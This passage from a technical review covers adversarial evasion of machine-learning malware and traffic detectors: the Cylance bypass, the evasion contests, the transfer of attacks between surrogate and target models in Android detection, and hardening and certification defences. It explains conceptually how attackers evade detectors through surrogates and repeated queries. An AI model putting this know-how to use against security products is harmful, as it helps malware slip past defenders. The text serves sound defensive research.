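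Ashkenazy and Zini published on 18 July without telling Cylance first, because they did not regard the problem as a software vulnerability. Three days later, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed a flaw but denied that it was a "universal bypass". It said the technique evaded one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". The company had already corrected the scoring on its own servers, and promised an update for customers' computers within days.

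Cylance added controls to detect feature tampering before it could affect the score, adjusted the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

"Universal" was an exaggeration, since roughly one file in six was still caught. But the vendor understated the flaw with the phrase "one of the anti-malware components". Permeh said the model took precedence over the product's signatures and hand-written rules. When the researchers ran the altered malware on a virtual machine with CylancePROTECT active, the product did not stop it. The vendor's notice to resellers, included in Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure*, advised customers to turn on memory protection and script control. Vice does not report whether those settings were on during the test.

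The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop the specific technique and make similar ones harder to find, but thought attackers could "almost certainly" still use the remaining features to evade the model. It reasoned that attacks had succeeded against similar neural networks in image recognition, and it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files made such attacks harder. It advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning. Ashkenazy and Zini also recommended a hybrid product, although it would need the frequent updates that Cylance had promised to avoid.

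### The contests of 2019 to 2021

A public contest that began in August 2019, the month of the CERT note, provided some evidence about program files. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* sets out the rules and describes the contest as unrelated to the Cylance case. Contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and three open-source models with their parameters, which made it a white-box test. They had to modify the programs to evade the models without changing what the programs did. Each program earned one point for each model it evaded, for a maximum of 150.

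About 70 people registered for the contest and 11 evaded at least one model, according to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, an account by one of the organisers. Two contestants scored all 150 points, and William Fleshman won because he finished a few hours earlier. Both evaded all three models, including a neural network that could count only evidence that a file was malicious.

Elastic warned that none of the models was fit for a real product. The organisers had set the thresholds low enough to catch all 50 original files, which gave the two neural networks false-positive rates above 50%. This made the networks useless in practice but harder to evade, because a malicious file had to score lower than over half of all benign files.

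The 2020 contest added a defender track and made the attack harder. A defence had to catch at least 90% of malware with a false-positive rate of at most 1% on files its developers had not seen, and classify a file within five seconds. Attackers again had 50 files, but saw only whether each model classified a file as malicious or benign. Ties went to the contestant who used the fewest queries. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* reports about 60 registrations but only two valid defences, to which the organisers added a baseline model. Five contestants evaded at least one model with working malware.

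The winning defence, by Quiring and colleagues, combined checks for signs of tampering with classifiers that used different features. It also kept a record of files it had flagged and rejected files that closely resembled them, which made it harder for an attacker to improve a file by trial and error. The system classified a file as malware if any component flagged it. The defence had an evasion rate of 23%, compared with 58% for the other entry and 94% for the baseline.

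The organisers calculated these rates using only working files that had evaded at least one of the three defences, so the rates rank the defences but exaggerate how often an attempt succeeded. Results also varied widely between attackers, which the rates do not show. One team got all 50 files past the winning defence, while another succeeded with 18% of its files and a third team with none.

The successful team, Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, used 741 queries, or about 15 per file. They had tested their files on local models first, and one of the three defences was their own. Quiring and colleagues observed that most contestants relied on general expertise in malware and did not attack the learning algorithm systematically. Their success therefore shows the limits of inspecting files without running them as much as a weakness of machine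 learning.

The organisers at first named another contestant, Ryan Reeves, the winner. They reversed the decision after finding that, for the last five days of the contest, a software error had let their system accept files that crashed.

Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) announced the third contest, which added a second attacker track for phishing, the use of fake web pages or messages to steal information. Four contestants evaded all the phishing models, and most contestants averaged only five to eight queries per success. In the malware track, six defences qualified, each with an FPR below 1%. For the first time, nobody achieved a perfect score there, and the top contestants got between 25 and 32 files past all six models.

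Ceschin and Botacin won both malware tracks. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* reports that they achieved 196 evasions with 600 queries, or about three queries per evasion. It also reports one query for every two evasions, which is correct only if sending a file to all six models counts as a single query. The previous year, 741 queries produced 150 evasions, or about five queries per evasion, which is comparable only if the organisers counted the same way.

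CUJO AI also reports that the best defences were evaded less than 0.2% of the time in almost 90,000 malware submissions. This is consistent with the attackers' results, because that rate allows up to about 180 evasions. The percentage includes every failed attempt, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one version of a file to work. The most skilful contestants can therefore get dozens of files past a defence that stops nearly every attempt.

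### Malware that antivirus products first missed

The contests had few participants and only a few dozen malicious files. Hyrum Anderson, who helped organise them, later worked with Joyce and colleagues on EMBER2024, a dataset of 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024. Its "challenge set" consists of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product missed at first.

The precision-based score of their detector fell sharply on these files, partly because malware was rarer in that test. ROC AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen malicious file higher than a randomly chosen benign one, does not depend on how rare malware is. It fell from 0.9969 on ordinary test data to 0.9542 on the challenge set, so the share of such pairs ranked wrongly rose almost 15-fold, from 0.31% to 4.58%.

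A ROC AUC of 0.9542 still means that, on average, the detector scored about 13,900 of the 303,000 benign test files as more suspicious than a given challenge file. An operator who lowered the threshold far enough to catch a typical challenge file could face thousands of false alarms. Joyce and colleagues therefore prefer PR AUC, the precision-based measure, which reflects those false alarms. They do not give a detection rate at a fixed FPR for the challenge set.

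The first row of the table shows both measures for the detector trained on all file types, and the other rows show them for detectors trained on one type each.

| Files | ROC AUC, ordinary test | ROC AUC, challenge set | PR AUC, ordinary test | PR AUC, challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.997 | 0.954 | 0.997 | 0.572 |
| Windows, 32-bit | 0.998 | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.665 |
| Windows, 64-bit | 0.999 | 0.950 | 0.999 | 0.465 |
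| Windows, .NET | 0.998 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.854 |
| Android | 0.987 | 0.910 | 0.988 | 0.237 |
| Linux | 0.993 | 0.931 | 0.993 | 0.601 |
| PDF | 0.991 | 0.907 | 0.993 | 0.784 |

PR AUC is a poor guide to which file type is hardest. PDFs have the second-highest PR AUC but the lowest ROC AUC on the challenge set. Malware made up about 12% of the PDF challenge test and only about 1% of the Android one, which made high precision easier to reach on PDFs.

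None of these scores is an attack success rate. Some of the malware may have escaped detection simply because it was new or rare, and nothing indicates that its developers were targeting this detector. The set also leaves out malware that antivirus products never detected, which the labelling rules would have counted as benign.

The challenge set is also easier in one respect than a working detector's task. Its files come from the whole collection period, including the year that supplied the training data. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, count 4,868 Windows files in the set, of which only 605 first appeared after the training period. For the other 88%, the detector could learn from malware of the same period or later, which a product facing a new file cannot do. Raff and Kapoor reported challenge-set results only for the 605 later files, but their task was to predict when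 a file first appeared, not whether it was malicious.

Another recent study, *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026), tested Windows detectors on a different collection with many obfuscated files, which are programs altered to conceal what they do. Detectors trained without this collection did much worse on it than on ordinary test data. Adding it to the training data made the detectors less accurate on SOREL-20M, a large and more conventional malware dataset. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the obfuscated collection and the other data.

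## Why attacks transfer: 1,764 pairings of Android malware detectors

The team that got all 50 files past the winning defence in the 2020 contest had first tested them on local models. Such testing helps only if attacks transfer from one model to another. Where transfer is common, hiding a model and limiting how often anyone can query it is a weak defence, because an attacker can still collect similar files and train a surrogate.

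Between 2016 and 2019, researchers proposed the main explanations of transfer, mostly after experiments on images. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026) tested transfer on Android malware, using 1,764 pairings of a surrogate with a target (the detector under attack).

### Similar decision boundaries

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five kinds of model to recognise handwritten digits. These were neural networks, decision trees, logistic regression (which scores a weighted sum of the pixels), support vector machines (which place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples) and nearest-neighbour models (which copy the label of the most similar training images). For each kind, they trained five models on separate sets of 10,000 images. They then built adversarial examples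 against one model and counted how many another model misclassified.

The transfer rate was above 94% between any two logistic regression models and at least 49% between any two neural networks. The models had no training images in common, so their shared mistakes could not have come from the quirks of one set of images.

Transfer between different kinds of model was less even. Across all pairings, the decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of the adversarial examples, and the neural network between 1% and 38%. Part of this spread arises because attacks built on the decision tree made changes about a tenth as large as most of the others. Papernot and colleagues also tried commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Using a surrogate trained on the answers to 800 queries, they got Amazon's classifier to misclassify 96% of the altered inputs and Google's to misclassify 89%.

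One explanation is that models trained for the same task have decision boundaries in nearly the same place. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured this in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* for three kinds of model, using handwritten digits and DREBIN, a collection of Android apps. They moved each input in a fixed direction and recorded the distance at which each model changed its answer. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the input. In one test on digits, the first model's boundary was about 4 units from the input, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of the first. An attack that goes slightly past one model's boundary will therefore usually cross the other model's boundary as well.

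Adversarial training did not move the boundary far enough to stop attacks from transferring. In the direction of the attack, the target's boundary was on average 0.32 units from the surrogate's when the target was an ordinary network, and 0.63 units when it was adversarially trained. To fool the adversarially trained target, the attack needed 1.64 units to cross the surrogate's boundary and another 0.63 to cross the target's. The total of 2.27 was well within the 5 units it was allowed.

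The malware measurements are less direct than those on digits. DREBIN's features are each 0 or 1, recording whether an app has some property, but Tramèr and colleagues measured distances by letting the features take values in between, which no real app has. Transfer is common but not inevitable. The researchers also built a version of the digit data on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both were vulnerable to direct attack.

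### Fragile patterns in the data

Similar boundaries still need an explanation. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that models learn the same fragile patterns because those patterns are really in the data. They use "feature" for any number f(x) that someone could compute from an input x, scaled so that its average is zero. With y = 1 for one class and y = −1 for the other, a feature is useful but not robust if

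$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0.$$

The first condition means that the feature usually indicates the correct class. The second means that an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class, on average, by choosing any change δ from the permitted set Δ. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not prevent a model from using such features.

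To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs from a standard set of ten classes so slightly that people would hardly notice, but enough for a neural network to misclassify each one. They then relabelled every photograph with the network's wrong answer, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. In a harder version, the new labels followed a fixed rule, so that everything a person could see in a picture pointed to the wrong class. Accuracy was then 43.7%, still far above the 10% that guessing would give. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

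The same experiment links fragile features to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. Attacks on the original network transferred most often to the designs that learned most from these pictures.

The Cylance model's reliance on traits of trusted software is a plausible example from malware detection. Another company's model, trained on similar files, could easily have a similar bias.

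Shared features do not account for every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues conceded. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separates examples that exploit patterns in the data from those that exploit a blind spot of one model. They attacked an image classifier, then tested each successful example on four copies that differed only in their random starting values. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels, about 40% of the successful examples had almost no effect on the copies. At 8 levels, the share fell to 0.2%. Exploiting a model's own blind spots often requires smaller changes, while larger changes tend to exploit patterns that other models have also learned.

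Having only two classes also makes transfer easier for malware than for images. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, reports that image attacks designed to produce one specific wrong answer rarely produce that same answer on another model. A malware detector can misclassify a malicious file only as benign, which is the result the attacker wants.

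### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple formula for how well an attack on one model works against another. It starts with the target's loss ℓ. For a small change δ to the features x, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla \ell.$$

Here ∇ℓ is the target's gradient, which has one slope per feature. The dot means multiplying each feature's change by its slope and adding up the results.

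The attacker doesn't know ∇ℓ, but can calculate the surrogate's gradient, written ∇ℓ̂. Among all changes of length e, the one that raises the surrogate's loss fastest points along this gradient:

$$\delta = e\,\frac{\nabla \hat{\ell}}{\lVert \nabla \hat{\ell} \rVert}.$$

Putting this change into the first formula gives the rise in the target's loss:

$$\Delta \ell \approx e\,\frac{\nabla \hat{\ell} \cdot \nabla \ell}{\lVert \nabla \hat{\ell} \rVert} = e\,\lVert \nabla \ell \rVert \cos\theta.$$

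The double bars stand for the length of a gradient, and θ is the angle between the two gradients. If both models respond to the features in the same proportions, cos θ is 1 and the attack works as well as a white-box attack. If their responses are unrelated, cos θ is close to 0 and the attack has almost no effect.

For example, suppose the target's gradient has length 4 and the attacker takes a step of length 1. With full knowledge of the target, the attacker could raise its loss by 4. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.75 gives a rise of 1 × 4 × 0.75 = 3, and one with a cosine of 0.1 gives only 0.4. If evasion requires a rise of 2, the first attack succeeds, but the second would need a step five times as long.

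Even a cosine of 0.1 is far better than chance when there are many features. With 10,000 features, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in either direction, so a random step of length 1 would change the loss by only about 0.04, and would lower it as often as raise it.

The target's gradient length stays in the formula, while the surrogate's cancels out. A target with a long gradient is therefore easier to evade whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Demontis and colleagues found that, within one type of model, the versions with more freedom to fit their training data had longer gradients and were easier to evade. Simpler models are therefore harder to evade, although a model that is too simple will be less accurate.

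Simpler models also made better surrogates on average. A very flexible model's loss has many small bumps, and an attack can end on a bump that exists only in that model, much like the blind spots that Crawford and colleagues later measured. A simpler model has a smoother loss, so an attack that works against it is more likely to work against other models.

The formula is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only for small steps, or for larger ones where the gradients barely change. Features that can only be 0 or 1 do not allow small steps, and decision trees have no useful gradients. Both models also have to use the same features, because the formula compares their gradients entry by entry. Experiments on images suggest that a common input matters. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks calculated on the raw image transferred between classifiers, but attacks on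 the numbers inside one network mostly did not.

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on DREBIN as well as on digits. They attacked 1,000 malicious apps by changing up to 30 of 5,000 features, with every detector's threshold set for an FPR of 0.5%. The main findings held, except that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were easy to evade on digits but much harder on malware. The digit attack shifted nearly every pixel slightly, which could change a tree's vote if it depended on whether one pixel's value was above 0.002. The malware attack changed only a few features, so it was unlikely to affect every tree. Results on images can therefore fail to hold for malware because the attacker has to make a different kind of change.

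### Seven detectors and three sets of features

The malware tests in these early studies altered lists of features rather than working apps. McFadden and colleagues restricted the attacker to a fixed set of changes that a real app could undergo without losing its malicious function. They used Hypercube, a dataset of 224,965 apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2024. About 10% count as malicious, meaning at least two antivirus products flagged them. *More Is Never Less* (2026), a later study that uses the same dataset, explains that Android suits such research because many different detectors can work from the same features, and because established methods exist for altering real apps and for testing detectors on apps newer than those they trained on.

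The seven detectors included two support vector machines, one of them designed to resist evasion, and a random forest. The other four used neural networks, each trained in a different way. One of these, DRMD, learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions. McFadden and colleagues trained each detector on three sets of features, with 10,000, 11,912 and 379 entries, and on apps from either 2021 or 2022.

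The surrogate and the target could each use any of seven detectors, three feature sets and two training years, which gives 7 × 7 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 1,764 pairings. The two never trained on the same apps, even when their training data came from the same year. Each target was tested on malware from the year after its training data. Everything was repeated with ten random seeds, which changed how the apps were divided and the models' starting values.

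The attacker could submit each malicious app to the target at most 20 times and learned only whether the target classified it as benign or malicious. An attack succeeded if the target classified any of these submissions as benign.

### Finished samples and learned strategies

An attacker can carry an attack from the surrogate to the target in two ways. The first is the classic transfer attack that the earlier theories describe, in which the attacker alters an app until it evades the surrogate and then sends that sample to the target unchanged. The second is to reuse a strategy, a learned rule for choosing the next permitted change, and keep altering the app as long as the target still detects it.

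Across all pairings, the finished samples succeeded 43.3% of the time and the strategy 78.8%. McFadden and colleagues kept the surrogates, the permitted changes and the learned strategies the same for both, so the difference comes from how the attacker used them.

| Difference between surrogate and target | Finished samples | Learned strategy | Average queries per app, strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
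| Training apps only | 59.4% | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Training year | 59.4% | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Type of detector | 44.7% | 87.4% | 5.8 |
| Feature set | 42.5% | 78.8% | 7.6 |
| All three | 41.3% | 73.0% | 8.5 |
| All pairings | 43.3% | 78.8% | 7.4 |

The averages in the last row are weighted towards the harder cases, because the surrogate and the target differ in both type and feature set in 1,008 of the 1,764 pairings.

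A finished sample fails so often because the attacker stopped altering it once it passed the surrogate. It may sit just beyond the surrogate's boundary, so it fails if the target's boundary is slightly further away. In the worked example, this is the attacker who takes one step of length 1 with a cosine of 0.1 and stops at a rise of 0.4. An attacker who transfers a strategy instead can keep altering the sample until the accumulated effect is large enough. Imperfect alignment then requires extra queries, but it need not prevent evasion.

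The comparison is uneven, however, because a finished sample gets one attempt and the strategy gets up to 20. As a control, McFadden and colleagues ran an attack that chose among the same permitted changes at random, also with up to 20 queries, and it succeeded 59.4% of the time. Random choice with repeated attempts therefore beat the finished samples by about 16 points, and the learned strategy added another 19. The extra attempts and the learning seem to matter about equally here, although their effects may not simply add together.

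On average, the strategy overtook the finished samples within three queries, so a limit on queries would have to be very strict to remove its advantage.

McFadden and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that strategies transfer across detectors and feature sets while finished samples do not. When all three properties differed, the strategy kept 76% of the success rate it had when only the training apps differed, and the finished samples kept 70% of theirs. Both became less effective at a similar pace, and the strategy's main advantage is that its success rate starts much higher.

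Even in the easiest pairings, where the surrogate and the target were of the same type and had the same features and training year, about 40% of the finished samples that evaded the surrogate failed against the target. Similar data leads to similar decision boundaries, as the early theories held, but the remaining differences still strongly affect whether a single attempt succeeds.

Earlier attacks on Android detectors also succeeded less often when the surrogate was a poor match for the target. The strongest ranked changes by their effect on the surrogate's score. It succeeded 77.7% of the time when the surrogate and target differed only in their training apps, but 65.2% over all pairings, less than six percentage points better than choosing changes at random. Another succeeded 56.6% of the time over all pairings, which was worse than random choice. The alignment formula predicts this pattern,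 because a surrogate's scores help only if the target responds to the same changes.

### What differs between surrogate and target

Attacks succeeded 96.6% of the time whether the surrogate was trained on apps from the same year as the defender's or from a different year. An attacker could evidently use somewhat older or newer data than the defender's. The years were only one apart, so the result may not hold over longer periods.

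The strategy succeeded more often as the target aged. It succeeded 70.0% of the time over all pairings with malware from the target's own training year. The rate rose to 89.4% with malware from two years later and 95.4% with malware from three years later. An ageing detector assigns lower confidence to the malware it still catches, so a smaller change is enough to hide that malware.

When the target was a different type of detector from the surrogate, the strategy's success rate fell to 87.4%. Both detectors still computed the same features, so a permitted change affected their inputs in the same way. They differed only in how they weighted those features, and the strategy could often compensate with more changes and more queries.

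A different feature set caused a larger drop, to 78.8%, because some changes then had no effect on the target. Of the permitted changes, 4,804 altered at least one entry in the largest feature set, but only 1,739 did so in the smallest. When the surrogate used a large set and the target used the smallest, many of the strategy's changes left the target's input unchanged. In the reverse case, the strategy was based on only a small part of what the target measured. The attack by Han and colleagues on network detectors depended on the feature set in the same way.

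The small feature set protected the detector because the surrogate used a different one. When the surrogate used the small set as well, the strategy succeeded 92.5% of the time, so an attacker who discovered or guessed the right feature set could remove the protection.

Attacks transferred more often when the labels were more reliable. McFadden and colleagues repeated the test on a version of the dataset that counted an app as malicious only if at least four antivirus products had flagged it. The strategy's success rate across all pairings rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. They suggest that clearer labels produced better surrogates, which were closer to the targets. The stricter rule also changed which malware was in the test, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the surrogates.

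### The detector that was hardest to evade

DRMD, the detector trained by reinforcement learning, resisted transferred attacks best. When the detector type, feature set and training year all differed, the finished samples evaded it 4.2% of the time and the strategy evaded it 41.1% of the time. The averages for all seven detectors in that setting were about 41% and 73%, respectively.

McFadden and colleagues attribute this to DRMD's unusual training, which they think gave it a boundary unlike those of the other six detectors. In the formula, the cosine between its gradient and theirs would be small, so a step that works well against another detector would do little against DRMD.

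Dissimilarity is probably not the only reason DRMD is harder to evade. The random attack isn't guided by a surrogate's boundary, yet in the pairings where only the training apps differed, it evaded DRMD 16.8% of the time and the other detectors between 54% and 83% of the time. Either most of the permitted changes must have had little effect on DRMD's decision, or its decision started further from the threshold.

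A well-prepared attacker can still evade DRMD. When the surrogate was another DRMD model with the same features and training year, the strategy succeeded 90.2% of the time. Under the stricter labelling rule, it succeeded every time, and even the random attack reached 57.0%. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports similar tests on detectors of faked images and warns that a low transfer rate may mean only that the surrogate and the target were a poor match. A defender who tests a product against attacks built on unrelated models could therefore greatly overestimate its security.

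### Limits of the Android results

For each seed and feature set, McFadden and colleagues tested the attacks only on malicious apps that all seven detectors caught before any attack. This makes the comparison between attacks fair, but it leaves out most of the malware. Even without an attack, detectors trained on 2021 data missed an average of 63.8% of the malicious apps from 2022.

The success rates therefore apply only to the minority of malware that was easiest to recognise. If an attacker hid 78.8% of the malware that such a detector still caught, the detector would catch only about 8% of the year's malware. Concept drift would cause most of the misses, and the attack would cause the rest.

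The attacker is also limited to a fixed set of changes. McFadden and colleagues kept this set almost constant across attacks to compare strategies, and they say their rates are not an upper limit on evasion. A larger or better set might succeed more often. They also used earlier measurements to calculate how each change would affect the features, so a success means that the detector classified the resulting feature values as benign. This is stronger evidence than an unrestricted feature-space attack provides, but weaker than running each altered app and checking what it does.

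The detectors are research models that examine an app without running it and classify each submission separately. A defence like the one Quiring and colleagues entered in the 2020 contest, which stored flagged files and rejected close copies, might stop a strategy that depends on repeated attempts. A product that also monitors what an app does on the phone would give the attacker a second obstacle. McFadden and colleagues instead tried to strengthen the detectors by training them on adversarial examples generated by REPLICANT.

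The study also covers only one platform and one app store. Windows programs and network traffic can be changed in different ways and produce different features, so the percentages may not carry over to them. The percentages also don't correspond to a fixed FPR, because McFadden and colleagues judged the detectors' ordinary performance mainly by F1. Stricter thresholds would make evasion even easier.

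## Two defences for traffic classifiers: PANTS and CertTA

Han and colleagues found that retraining network detectors on altered lists of features brought a small and unstable benefit. Liu and colleagues have since advised defenders to work with altered traffic instead. Two defences published at USENIX Security in August 2025 do this. Jin and Apostolaki (2025), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, retrain a classifier on realistic altered traffic. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertTA*, calculate how far an attacker could change a flow without changing the classifier's decision.

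### Training on traffic that cannot exist

Standard adversarial training uses examples generated by PGD or a similar algorithm, which adjusts each feature separately and can therefore produce impossible combinations. Jin and Apostolaki give the example of an intrusion detector whose features include the shortest and longest gaps between packets. The algorithm may change these values until the shortest gap is longer than the longest one. A model trained on this example learns to resist an attack that nobody can carry out.

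Other examples are flows that could exist but that the attacker cannot produce. Suppose a flow has 100 packets in 10 seconds, and the algorithm keeps the duration but lowers the rate to 6 packets a second. Many real flows have 60 packets in 10 seconds, but an attacker who can only add packets cannot turn the original into one. A change can also stop the flow from serving its purpose. Delaying the packets of an internet call until they resemble web browsing might fool a classifier, but would make the call unusable.

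Such examples can lower accuracy because training moves the model's decision boundary to fit them, and the model may then misclassify ordinary traffic nearby. Jin and Apostolaki tried two ways of training on PGD examples. Standard adversarial training, which replaces the training flows with PGD examples at every step, made the models harder to fool but less accurate. Adding PGD examples to the ordinary training data and retraining finished models kept accuracy high but gave no protection. Jin and Apostolaki claim in their introduction that unrealistic examples both lower accuracy and add little robustness, but neither method had both effects.

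### How PANTS produces realistic examples

PANTS combines two programs. The first is an attack algorithm, such as PGD, that searches for feature values the classifier gets wrong. For models without useful gradients, such as random forests, PANTS uses an algorithm that doesn't need them. The search can't determine whether any real flow has the values it finds.

The other program is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. It takes a list of conditions on unknown quantities and either finds values that meet them all or proves that none exist. In PANTS, the unknowns are the times and sizes of packets. The conditions describe how the classifier computes its features, which changes the attacker can make, what network protocols allow, and how much a flow can change and still serve its purpose.

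For example, suppose the gaps between a flow's packets are 2, 3 and 5 seconds. The attacker can only lengthen them, by at most 2 seconds in total (20% of their sum). If the search's target is an average gap of 3.5 seconds and a longest gap of 5, the solver can meet it by lengthening the first gap to 2.5 seconds. If the target is an average of 4.5 seconds, the gaps would have to add up to 13.5 seconds, which is over the limit of 12, so the solver reports that no such flow exists.

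When this happens, PANTS drops some of the feature values from the search, because a flow can often fool the classifier without matching them all. It always keeps the conditions on validity, the attacker's abilities and the flow's purpose. It then runs the classifier on the new flow to confirm that the classification is wrong.

The developer adds these flows to the training data with their correct labels, retrains the model, and repeats the process against the new version. The developer also adds flows that the solver produced but the model still classified correctly, because they lie close to the decision boundary and help the model place it. Since PANTS changes only the training data, it can harden random forests as well as neural networks.

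The weakest part is the condition that an altered flow must still serve its purpose. Jin and Apostolaki assume, for instance, that a flow still works if the attacker adds no more than 20% to its duration. They did not test this by sending altered flows over a live network, whereas Han and colleagues ran such a test on virtual machines. The right limit probably varies by application, since a delay that hardly affects a file download could spoil a call.

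### Three tasks, none of them intrusion detection

Jin and Apostolaki tested PANTS on three tasks. For each task, the table gives the range of the models' accuracy on ordinary traffic before and after hardening.

| Task | Data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting VPN traffic | 8,577 flows, 71% of them without a VPN | 89.0–94.0% | 86.0–93.8% |
| Identifying the app | 7,134 flows from 18 mobile apps | 76.7–82.1% | 74.0–81.4% |
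| Estimating video resolution | 37,274 one-second samples, 11 resolutions | 78.2–82.2% | 79.0–81.7% |

None of these tasks is intrusion detection. The closest is detecting traffic from a virtual private network (VPN), which carries a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel, because the traffic falls into two classes and some users want to hide which one theirs is in. But VPN traffic is not malicious in itself. Identifying apps can support anomaly detection, while estimating the resolution of video calls serves only network management.

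The number of classes also affects the success rates. PANTS generally counts any wrong label as a success, so an altered flow from one of 18 apps can succeed in 17 ways. A malicious flow evades a two-class detector only if the detector calls it benign, so these rates do not measure how often attacks would evade an intrusion detector.

For each task, Jin and Apostolaki trained four models. A simple neural network and a random forest used statistics about the flow. The other two used the sequence of packet sizes, directions and times. They were a convolutional network, which detects local patterns, and a transformer, the design behind large language models.

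The motivating example is an operator that gives games and other real-time apps a faster route through the network. The developer of another app could disguise its traffic to get the same treatment. With full knowledge of the model and control of one end of the connection, such an attacker fooled the simple neural network 81.12% of the time, the convolutional network 94.25% and the transformer 99.80%.

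These figures are far above the typical result. Across all tasks, models and two types of attacker, PANTS succeeded on a median of 35.31% of the original flows. One type controlled an end of the connection, and the other sat between the two ends and could only delay packets. On the same tests, an earlier black-box attack based on reinforcement learning had a median of 19.57%. An earlier white-box attack, which the researchers could run only on the convolutional networks and transformers, had a median of 10.31%.

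### What the hardening achieved

After retraining the models, Jin and Apostolaki attacked them with PANTS and both earlier attacks. They trained the reinforcement-learning attack again for each hardened model, so the test did not just replay flows that had fooled the original model. The hardened models were 57.65% more robust against PANTS, 49.98% against the reinforcement-learning attack and 50.52% against the white-box attack, which gives the paper's headline average of 52.7%.

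These must be relative reductions in the attack success rate, because a rate with a median of about 10% could not typically fall by 50 percentage points. If PANTS reduced the attack's success rate against the convolutional network from 94.25% by the average amount, the attack would still succeed about 45% of the time.

The gain in robustness depended largely on the choice of training examples. When Jin and Apostolaki hardened the models with flows from the reinforcement-learning attack, the average gain was only 21.8%, mostly against that same attack. They suggest that the attack keeps exploiting one weakness instead of finding new ones. Adding synthetic traffic that imitated ordinary flows but was not designed to fool the model gave almost no protection.

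The paper's claim that hardening does not sacrifice accuracy is only roughly true. The lowest accuracy fell by about three percentage points for VPN detection and nearly as much for app identification, though it rose slightly for video. An operator choosing routes might hardly notice the drop, but an intrusion detector that wrongly flagged another 3% of benign flows would raise about 30,000 more false alarms a day on a network with a million daily flows. Accuracy alone does not show whether the extra errors would be false alarms or missed attacks.

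Jin and Apostolaki also tested two of the app-identification models against 16 attackers with different knowledge and abilities. They had hardened both models against only one of these attackers, but the hardening still helped against stronger ones. The simple neural network was 72% more robust against an attacker who could make twice as many changes and had an ability absent from training.

They suggest that training on realistic examples moves the model away from the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. That would account for the result, but the test measured only attack success, not which patterns the model had learned. All 16 attackers altered traffic in broadly similar ways, so the result may not hold for an entirely different method. The training and test flows came from random splits of the same datasets, so the experiments did not test the effect of concept drift.

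PANTS does most of its computation before the classifier is deployed. It produced about 1.7 altered flows a second on average, but only about 0.3 when the model used flow statistics and the attacker could only delay packets. Hardening took between 1.16 and 180 altered flows for each original one. At the average speed, generating these for a training set of 5,700 flows, about the size of the one for app identification, would take between an hour and a week. An operator can shorten that by running many solvers in parallel. Jin and Apostolaki consider the time acceptable because operators rarely retrain traffic classifiers. It would be more of a problem for a detector that needs frequent updates.

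The operator also needs full access to the model, which rules out many commercial products. Transfer between models is a partial solution. In most pairings of the four app-identification models, over half of the flows built to fool one model also fooled the other. A customer could therefore use a surrogate model to find flows that a closed product is likely to get wrong, though only the vendor could retrain the product.

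### Randomised smoothing

Jin and Apostolaki acknowledge that PANTS provides no guarantee against attacks they did not try. A certificate provides such a guarantee within a stated limit. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain certificates because it needs only the model's outputs, so it works with almost any model design. Exact methods must trace a range of possible inputs through every layer of a network, which takes a great deal of computation for large models.

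Smoothing makes many copies of a flow's list of features and adds a little random noise to each. The model classifies every copy, and the majority answer becomes the decision. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applies a formula that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability that the model gives the majority answer on a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It is 0 when p is 50%, about 1 when p is 84%, and about 1.64 when p is 95%. R is the certified radius. If an attacker's change has length R or less, the majority answer stays the same. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the features.

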